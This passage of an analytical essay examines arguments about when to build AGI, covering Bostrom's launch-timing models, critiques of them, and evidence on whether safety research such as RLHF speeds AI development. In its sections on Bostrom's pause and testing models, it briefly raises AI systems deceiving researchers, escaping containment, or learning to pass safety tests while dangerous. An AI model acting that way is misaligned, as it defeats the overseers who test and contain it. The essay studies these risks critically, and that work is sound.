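A permanent ban on AGI would very probably count as permanent stagnation, although the definition doesn't mention AI. A civilisation without AGI could still cure diseases and settle other planets, but it is hard to see how it could approach the greatest possible productivity while forbidding machines that do intellectual work faster and more cheaply than people.

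Toby Ord thinks a permanent freeze on all technology would probably be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could never fulfil its potential. Whether the same is true of giving up AGI alone depends on how much of that potential requires AGI, and Ord leaves the potential largely undefined.

People with different views of a good future have much less reason to agree about stagnation than about extinction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential risk is badly named*, points out that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction. How much priority stagnation deserves depends on which kind of development someone values, and how much they value it. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that a preference for advanced technology is built into the definition. Someone who thinks people could live equally well without AGI has no reason to call its absence a catastrophe.

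But both of Bostrom's definitions require the loss to be permanent. In 2002 he wrote that even a worldwide dark age would not be an existential disaster if it eventually ended. Under either definition, a thousand-year moratorium on AGI would not be an existential disaster as long as humanity survived it and then continued. The definitions support wanting AGI eventually, even after a very long wait.

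The 2002 paper also makes a case for speed. Bostrom wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks". He was thinking mainly of nanotechnology, particularly self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that could destroy the biosphere. A superintelligence could help people build defences against such robots quickly, whereas having the robots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

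This argument is close to what Cremer and Kemp suspected, because it recommends an advanced technology as a means to an end. But that end is preventing extinction, a goal most people share. If superintelligence is itself the largest risk, as Ord believes, building it early is worthwhile only if it prevents more danger from other sources than hurrying adds.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

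Bostrom's best-known argument about delay starts as an argument for haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, if humanity colonised it. He assumed 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each able to support about 10<sup>10</sup> people, or 10<sup>23</sup> in all. On these figures, every second of delay in colonisation means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. He put the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second if advanced civilisations ran human minds on computers powered by the stars.

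Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of faster technological progress, even though these numbers seem to make speed more valuable than almost anything else. Extinction would lose all of the potential lives, while a delay would lose only those that could have been lived during it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years to use them, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of the total, so a ten-million-year delay loses about 1%. He therefore concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

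At that rate, a total utilitarian should accept a century's delay if it lowers the risk by one in ten million. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a smaller loss from each year of delay, so an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the same wait. Later writers seem to have accepted that safety matters more than speed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than the loss from doing it late.

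A total utilitarian might still oppose a pause for two reasons that don't depend on impatience. First, something else might destroy humanity during the pause. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else. If safe superintelligence would remove those other risks, a century's pause would have to reduce the risk from AI by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile.

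Second, the pause might never end. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but had a 6% chance of becoming permanent. If nearly all the value of the future depends on AGI, the pause slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome, from 90% to about 89% (0.94 × 0.95). Someone with these values could be willing to wait ten thousand years for AGI and still vote against a ten-year moratorium because they thought governments would never lift it. Cremer and Kemp could fairly criticise that person for treating a permanent ban as nearly as bad as extinction, but they could not fairly say that the person wants AGI soon.

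### Counting only people who already exist

On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who already exist matter. Extinction is bad because it kills them, and the trillions of people who would otherwise have lived later don't add to the loss. One argument for leaving out future people is that any large decision changes which people are born. If governments delay AGI by fifty years, different couples will meet and have different children. Most future people would then not have existed without the delay, so it doesn't make them better or worse off.

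The timing of AGI may still matter on a person-affecting view. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if nobody alive today will see the benefits of colonising space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a terrible disaster but one comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He thought speed mattered more if advanced technology might arrive in time to stop ageing, because people alive today could then gain enormously, and more of them would die before they could benefit with each year of waiting. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but someone with a person-affecting view has to balance them.

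Bostrom had already pointed out in the 2002 paper that if a desirable future must include most people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether "desirable" should be defined that way.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs in detail the risks of developing superintelligence against the losses from not developing it. Bostrom objects to comparing its development with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette goes on living, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare it with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

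His first model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and if the chance never rose, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

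(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because it cured many diseases but couldn't stop ageing, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as the years people would have had otherwise, the limit would rise to 67%. The 97% is therefore not relevant for a reader who doubts that superintelligence would do much about ageing, though even 33% is far more risk than most people would accept in an ordinary technology.

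A total utilitarian who had to choose between launching AGI now and never launching it would also take enormous risks. Suppose humanity could achieve only a tenth as much without AGI as with it. Launching would then have the higher expected value unless the chance of extinction were above 90%. Someone who thought a world without AGI would be just as good would accept no risk. So if the only choice is now or never, the decision depends on how good people think AGI would be, and both views can lead to a reckless gamble. The two views lead to different choices once it is possible to wait.

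### When to launch

Bostrom adds waiting by assuming that safety research makes the launch less dangerous each year. The model needs four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub>, the yearly death rate before superintelligence, is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*<sub>1</sub>, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *p* is the probability that launching now would kill everyone.
- *k* is the rate at which *p* falls. With *k* = 0.1 it falls by about a tenth of its current value each year.

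A successful launch gives each survivor 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years of life on average. If everyone waits a little longer, they gain in two ways. They live through the wait itself, and the launch becomes safer at a rate of *kp*. But people die at a rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> while they wait, and those who die miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The best moment to launch is when the gains from waiting exactly equal the loss:

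1 + *kp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

Solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*k* + *m*<sub>0</sub>)

With *k* = 0.1, this is about 19.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. By then about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died of other causes, but average life expectancy from the start is about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

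The formula gives the following waits for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 10% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | None | 9.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 1.5 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts high and safety research is slow but still useful, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and is soon over if research is very fast. At a starting risk of 10%, three of the four rates give no wait, which is probably the most alarming result in the table. With *k* = 0.1, a year's delay would reduce the risk at launch by about one percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, so launching immediately is the better option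 in the model, even with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

A total utilitarian can use nearly the same reasoning, but the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity, rather than that a particular person dies. On Ord's estimates, the chance of that is about 0.07% a year, compared with 2.5% for an individual's death. If we also assume that safe superintelligence would end the other risks, and ignore the tiny loss from expanding into space later, the total utilitarian with *k* = 0.1 should launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.7%. That takes 43 years from a starting risk of 50%, and 27 years from 10%. The total utilitarian, who cares most about the distant future, therefore waits decades longer than someone concerned with a particular person's survival. These figures are only as good as Ord's estimates, but the difference between the two views is large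 enough to remain even if those estimates are considerably wrong.

Bostrom adjusts his model for people who care less about benefits the further off they are. A life of 1,400 years is then worth less to them now, so they should be more careful with the years they already have. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the 50% example from 9.5 to about 11.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, the wait shortens to about 6.7 years. Further improvements in the quality of life shorten the wait by less and less. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should wait about 3.4 years, because the delay would still raise their chance of getting it.

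He also considers people who would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Such people give less weight to the thousandth extra year than to the tenth. Using typical figures from health economics, he finds they should wait somewhat longer, but the overall pattern stays the same.

### Fast development and a short pause

The simple model assumes that safety research makes steady progress and that somebody could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom replaces this with two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. The second begins when a developer has AGI but hasn't deployed it widely. He expects very rapid progress in the first few weeks or months of this phase, because researchers can test the system they are worried about and use it to help with their work. Progress then stays fairly fast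 for perhaps another year, until the easy problems run out.

If this is right, a year's pause just after developers reach AGI makes the launch much safer than a year's pause now. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also choose the pace of the first phase, it would often be best to speed it up to reach the productive period sooner. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

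The conclusion depends heavily on the early burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes but does not demonstrate. Researchers may well learn more from the real system. However, a system capable enough to help with safety research may also be able to deceive the researchers or escape from their laboratory, so this would be the worst time to be unsure about its goals. The policy also requires a developer to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Reports that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been hard to contain suggest that both difficulties are more than theoretical.

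In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but can test it. The risk could have any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and riskier systems fail the tests more often. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His model also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, which leaves out the possibility of a dangerous system that has learned to pass.

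The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would tend to move faster. Bostrom rejects the opposite view, that a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young. He thinks people undervalue extra years in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

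Medical progress could make a long wait for AGI much more attractive. If people became confident that some treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Someone who wants to save existing people but fears AGI therefore has good reason to fund research on ageing.

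Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, exempt military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis covers one perspective and does not on its own support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, who would be included in the analysis from an impersonal perspective that he left for later work.

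### The patient's consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström expresses shock that Bostrom, a leading theorist of existential risk, wrote the 2026 paper. He calls the caveat a deniability clause because, if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they are only what a person-affecting view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are also responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when they believe there may be little time left to publish the rest.

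He has a point about emphasis. The abstract compares superintelligence to surgery without saying that the comparison is valid on only one view, and a politician could easily remember the surgery and forget the caveat. But the caveat has substance, because Bostrom had already published an analysis in 2003 that counted future generations, and there he recommended safety over speed. Readers need both papers to see how much the conclusion depends on whose interests count.

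Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. He doesn't cite a survey, but the guess is plausible. If someone replied that these people are confused about their own interests, Häggström would call that paternalism, and he doesn't favour paternalism that risks everybody's life to give them something they never asked for.

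Readers made similar complaints when Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum. One noted that patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas the paper's calculations leave the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that he had considered people's concern for their families. He expects that worry about grandchildren, which is a reason to wait, and worry about elderly parents, which is a reason to hurry, roughly cancel out. This reply covers concern for relatives who are already alive but not the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom agreed needed separate treatment.

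Another reader thought the person-affecting view was too selfish to use in making decisions for society. Bostrom answered that governments already use a narrower one, since they care little about people in future millennia and not much more about foreigners. The reader pointed out that governments plan decades or centuries ahead on nuclear waste and climate change. Bostrom thought they spent far less on such things than on comforts for current citizens, and often left future generations in debt. Both descriptions of governments are probably accurate. But Bostrom's reply doesn't address the reader's other point, that voters can care less about future people than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction.

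Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launching AGI. One commenter changed Bostrom's simple model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk and *k* = 0.1, this change lengthens the wait from nine and a half years to about twenty and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 7%.

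The sharpest forum objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the first model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, it is better than the first, because the survivors could rebuild.

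Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out fairness, which is one reason he went on to build others. He also said that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. These are good reasons not to treat life expectancy as a complete guide to action. They also cast doubt on the later models, because none of them includes a rule against killing people without their agreement, and launching at a high risk can still be optimal under them.

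Critics also questioned the models' best and worst outcomes. The worst is that everyone dies, but a superintelligence, or a small group controlling one, might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The best is that everyone gets a long and healthy life, although whoever controls the technology might not share it. Allowing for either possibility would favour more caution. Other critics said the paper should have estimated the chance of extending life without AGI, for example through better medicine or by freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a longer wait reasonable, but noted that research on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

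Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. A patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 19% risk of death, but a surgeon who operated on a whole city without consent to raise its average life expectancy would go to prison. The surgery comparison is a good argument for letting people take a risk, but not for letting a company or a government take it for them.

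### Which values favour speed?

Cremer and Kemp traced the field's advice to the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Bostrom's papers suggest that these three views have different implications for AGI.

Total utilitarianism and strong longtermism give people a reason to want AGI eventually, if they think the best futures depend on it. They also give people a reason to wait for decades or longer while the risk falls. In Bostrom's work, the strongest case for moving quickly leaves out future generations, and so rejects longtermism, one pillar of the techno-utopian approach. It still relies on another pillar, transhumanism, because people now alive have so much to gain only if superintelligence could extend their lives by centuries.

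This makes longtermism a poor explanation for why Ord didn't recommend a delay. If he thought a delay was feasible and wouldn't become permanent, longtermism should have led him to recommend it. Doubts about feasibility explain the omission much better.

Longtermism is a better explanation for why so few people in the field recommend giving up AGI forever. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes conditions for lifting the halt it wants. Someone who doesn't regard a future without AGI as a catastrophe could reasonably ask why the halt should ever end. Cremer and Kemp are right that the answer depends on values most people have never endorsed.

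People who want AGI soon are more likely to be motivated by hopes for people alive now, including themselves, or by money and ambition. Häggström worried that the 2026 paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose essays describe AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. By November Amodei was calling for a speed limit, so he had not taken the paper as a reason to go as fast as possible. Curing diseases within the lifetime of people who have them is a much more common argument for AGI than settling the Virgo Supercluster, and critics who blame longtermism for the hurry will have no answer to it.

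## Does safety research speed up or excuse the building of AGI?

The last step in Cremer and Kemp's argument is that advice to do alignment research supports the development of AGI, which they consider dangerous. This could be true even if every alignment researcher dreaded AGI, because other people decide what to do with the results. A safety method might make AI systems more useful, and so more profitable to build. Developers might also decide that the method makes it safe to go faster. And safety research might give a company a good reputation, which helps it win over staff, investors and governments. Researchers have measured parts of the first effect, have studied the second mostly with mathematical models, and have so far only argued about the third. Safety research can also slow AGI down, by showing that a system is too dangerous to build or release.

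### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a safety method that made AI more useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its predictions as the reward when training the first. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022.

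In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano concluded that the research had not done more harm than good. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, so investment would have come later but more suddenly. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

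A critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger. The critic argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had started a race between Google and Microsoft, which the critic compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. A defender of the research replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models had become. Their estimates turned out to be fairly close once the critic explained that the $10 billion was out of a total of $200–500 billion. The defender estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the $10 billion did perhaps three to five times as much to speed up AGI as other AI investment.

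These numbers are all guesses, since nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without RLHF. But even five times the defender's highest estimate is less than five months. That is short compared with the pauses that campaigners want, though longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic recently delayed its next training run. Whether RLHF was worth it depends on how much it has helped safety research, which is just as hard to estimate. The critic pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. A defender who uses that argument to dismiss the harm therefore can't claim full credit for the benefits.

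Future alignment research could have a larger effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might advance from AGI to superintelligence, suggests that alignment problems may themselves slow progress in capabilities, because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, solving those problems would speed up that progress. The study mostly sets the issue aside, assuming for the sake of argument that researchers will solve alignment well enough, but it also lists how to carry out a deliberate slowdown as a question that needs research.

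### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety and capability are linked in dozens of existing models. The researchers combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how well the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are the same, and −100% means that they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a test of capability.

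| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Being confident only when right | 20.1% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safety training | −31.4% |
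| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They think this happens because people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, because companies want to look responsible, and because researchers want grants. They did not measure how often it happens for any of these reasons.

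Ren and colleagues' results show that some "safety" scores would have gone up anyway as models improved. Work that only raises those scores adds little, and they advise safety researchers to choose problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. The correlations don't show that safety research makes models more capable. Older children tend to be both taller and better at reading, but learning to read doesn't make them taller. To measure the effect of safety research on capabilities directly, researchers would have to apply a safety method to a model and test whether its capabilities improved, whereas Ren and colleagues compared different models.

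Newer findings are broadly similar, with complications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on the ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks correlated more closely with their rankings on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, meaning more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

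One of their examples is a widely used test of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and scores on this test follow scores on reasoning more closely than scores on other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

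The result also depends on how a benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. Scores that counted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The proportion of safety benchmarks that appear to measure capability therefore depends on which benchmarks and scores researchers pick, and Ren and colleagues' "around half" is not a general fact about safety research.

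### When better safety leads to more risk

Safer methods may lead AI developers to take more risks, just as better brakes may lead a driver to go faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it could cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research. Suppose a developer can build its next system carefully, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, or quickly, with a 10% chance. To finish first, it will accept up to five extra percentage points of risk. The table shows what happens as safety methods improve.

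| Danger compared with the start | Risk if careful | Risk if quick | Developer's choice | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 10% | Careful | 2% |
| Half | 1% | 5% | Quick | 5% |
| A quarter | 0.5% | 2.5% | Quick | 2.5% |
| An eighth | 0.25% | 1.25% | Quick | 1.25% |

At first, halving the danger of both options more than doubles the actual risk, because the developer switches to building quickly. The world is better off only once the methods are more than five times as good as they were at the start. After the switch, every further improvement lowers the risk, because the developer has no faster option to move to. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a worry with developers who are still being careful, rather than those already building as fast as they can.

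A method that only seems to work is worse. If the developer believes that building quickly now carries a 5% risk when it still carries 10%, the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. Some critics of RLHF feared such false reassurance, because RLHF trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, and some harmful behaviour looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it. A benchmark that mostly measures capability could mislead developers in the same way, since a more powerful model would seem safer.

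Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence illustrates risk compensation. In his example, the risk of extinction starts at 50%, and people now alive do best to wait nine and a half years, until it has fallen to about 19%. If a breakthrough halved the starting risk to 25%, they would do best to wait only two and a half years and would still launch at about 19%. Fewer of them would die while waiting, but the chance of extinction at launch would be the same. Faster yearly progress in safety research, by contrast, would lower the risk at launch.

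A similar problem arises in Grace's simple model of an AI race. If safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 40%, both sides would switch from not building AI to building it, with at least a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied the effect more formally in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two rival states that can use a new technology before they know how to limit its dangers. They found that if the rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. They also found that a state slightly behind a bitter rival may cut corners to catch up.

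*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later level of capability less dangerous. In its model, a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and gets from the first milestone to the second in 18 months. A slower lab reaches each level knowing more about safety, but spends more months there, exposed to the danger of having such a system in use. If safety research is productive enough, the lab therefore has a reason to slow down, because safety research can continue even during a complete pause in capability research.

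All of these results follow from assumptions rather than observations of AI companies. There is a little experimental evidence about people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The player who got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

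If people compensate for risk, they should play unsafely more often when the maximum risk is lower. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found almost none. The 10% group played unsafely somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. The opponent's last move mattered much more, since players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

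The researchers had not planned the analysis that found these patterns, and the 338 people in it were playing for small sums, with no danger to anyone else. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how executives would respond to an alignment breakthrough, but it suggests that the models may exaggerate how closely people adjust their behaviour to the level of risk. If rivals' moves matter more than the level of risk, a safety method could do most harm by helping one company pull ahead, because the others would then take more risks to catch up.

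### The doomed climber

Three philosophers have argued that safety measures could be worse than useless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, since a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up would kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

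1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, by which they mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone can accept, that we shouldn't make AI safer. They consider three ways to resolve the puzzle.

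Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, they argue, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead of safety, and the later that happened, the worse it would be.

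Others hope to make failures less harmful, for example by limiting how much damage a system can do. The philosophers think such measures face the same difficulties, and that repairing a catastrophe is usually harder than preventing one. But they concede that some measures both help prevent a catastrophe and reduce its harm. Handholds fixed to the rock would help the climber up and also give her something to grab if she fell, so they might be worth having even if she fell from higher up.

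The third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack destroys a town instead of a village, but we should obviously still save it. Likewise, if people would keep building more powerful AI after an early disaster, the worst disaster will happen anyway, and safety measures that prevent the early one will at least spare its victims.

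Cappelen and colleagues answer that we can't be sure the later disasters are coming, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is a fair point, but their argument then works only if people learn from early failures. Elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people could learn quickly enough to keep up with AI. If they're right, letting a weaker system kill 10,000 people would mostly add to the deaths.

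The climber in their example also never comes down. If people could stop AI development before the first failure, the first premise would be false, and safety measures would be useful in the meantime. The argument is therefore a better case for stopping than against safety research while development continues. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence, but leave the policy question open.

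They also suggest a simpler way safety could do harm. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and dangerous AI will arrive sooner. This argument holds even if failure isn't certain, because it depends only on investors responding to how safe AI seems.

### A reputation for safety

Concern about safety has been central to Anthropic's public image since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. The company has given two main reasons for building frontier models. The first is that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. The second is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

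The second reason uses the belief in inevitability that Cremer and Kemp criticise to justify a business plan. It was easier to accept from a small company following others than from one of the leaders, which sets a pace that its rivals have to match. Giving outside researchers access to other companies' models could also meet much of the first reason, although those companies would have to agree.

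Anthropic could once answer the charge that it was racing like everyone else by pointing to its 2023 policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, on the grounds that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. That argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it, so less now distinguishes Anthropic from the rest.

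On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center is a research and advocacy group where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked. According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

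Over the following two weeks, Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if this hurt the company, and Amodei called for a speed limit and put off the next training run. These are better answers than restating the company's mission, because delay costs money. But a six-week delay costs little, and Anthropic alone decides whether to wait longer.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a reputation for safety speeds up AI development. A good study would have to show that investors, recruits or regulators treated a company differently because of its safety research, and that the company built more powerful AI as a result. So far, we have evidence only that companies have the means to mislead. For example, Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported a question-answering test as a safety measure, although its designers had included it only for comparison and its correlation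 with capability was 76.8%. They did not show that anybody trusted the company more because of it.

A reputation can also restrain a company. Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise to pause only because it had made one.

### Does alignment crowd out democratic questions?

Safety research could also excuse the building of AGI by drawing attention away from whether people want it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say that people who take superintelligence for granted ask how to align it, when the public should be asking what kinds of AI it wants, who should build them and under what limits. On their account, companies benefit because safety research lets them look responsible without answering for present harms.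 Extinction is also a convenient risk for a business to worry about, because it would threaten profits only if it happened, and profits would no longer matter then.

Their main evidence is about money and influence. They say that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. They also report that in 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

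Both facts are weaker evidence than they seem. The notes to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* cite a 2023 overview of AI safety funding in general for the $336 million, so the figure may include policy work. A large sum for alignment also doesn't show that anyone else got less, because donors who worry about extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics. The story about the senator shows that a safety funder gained access to lawmakers, but not what the adviser recommended. Loi and colleagues would need to show that alignment research led legislators or journalists to give less time to democratic questions, and they don't try to.

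Their claim about attention is more plausible than their claim about money, because a parliamentary committee has limited time. It also fits the vague advice on governance in Ord's appendix. But recent news is evidence against it. Safety researchers and company leaders who now call for limits on AI have made whether to build it, and how fast, a much more prominent political question than it was in 2021. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and long-term harms could in theory support each other, but they think this is impossible while long-term thinkers always rank extinction first. A safety researcher who wants binding public limits on AI companies is at least a partial counterexample.

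### Research that gives people reasons to stop

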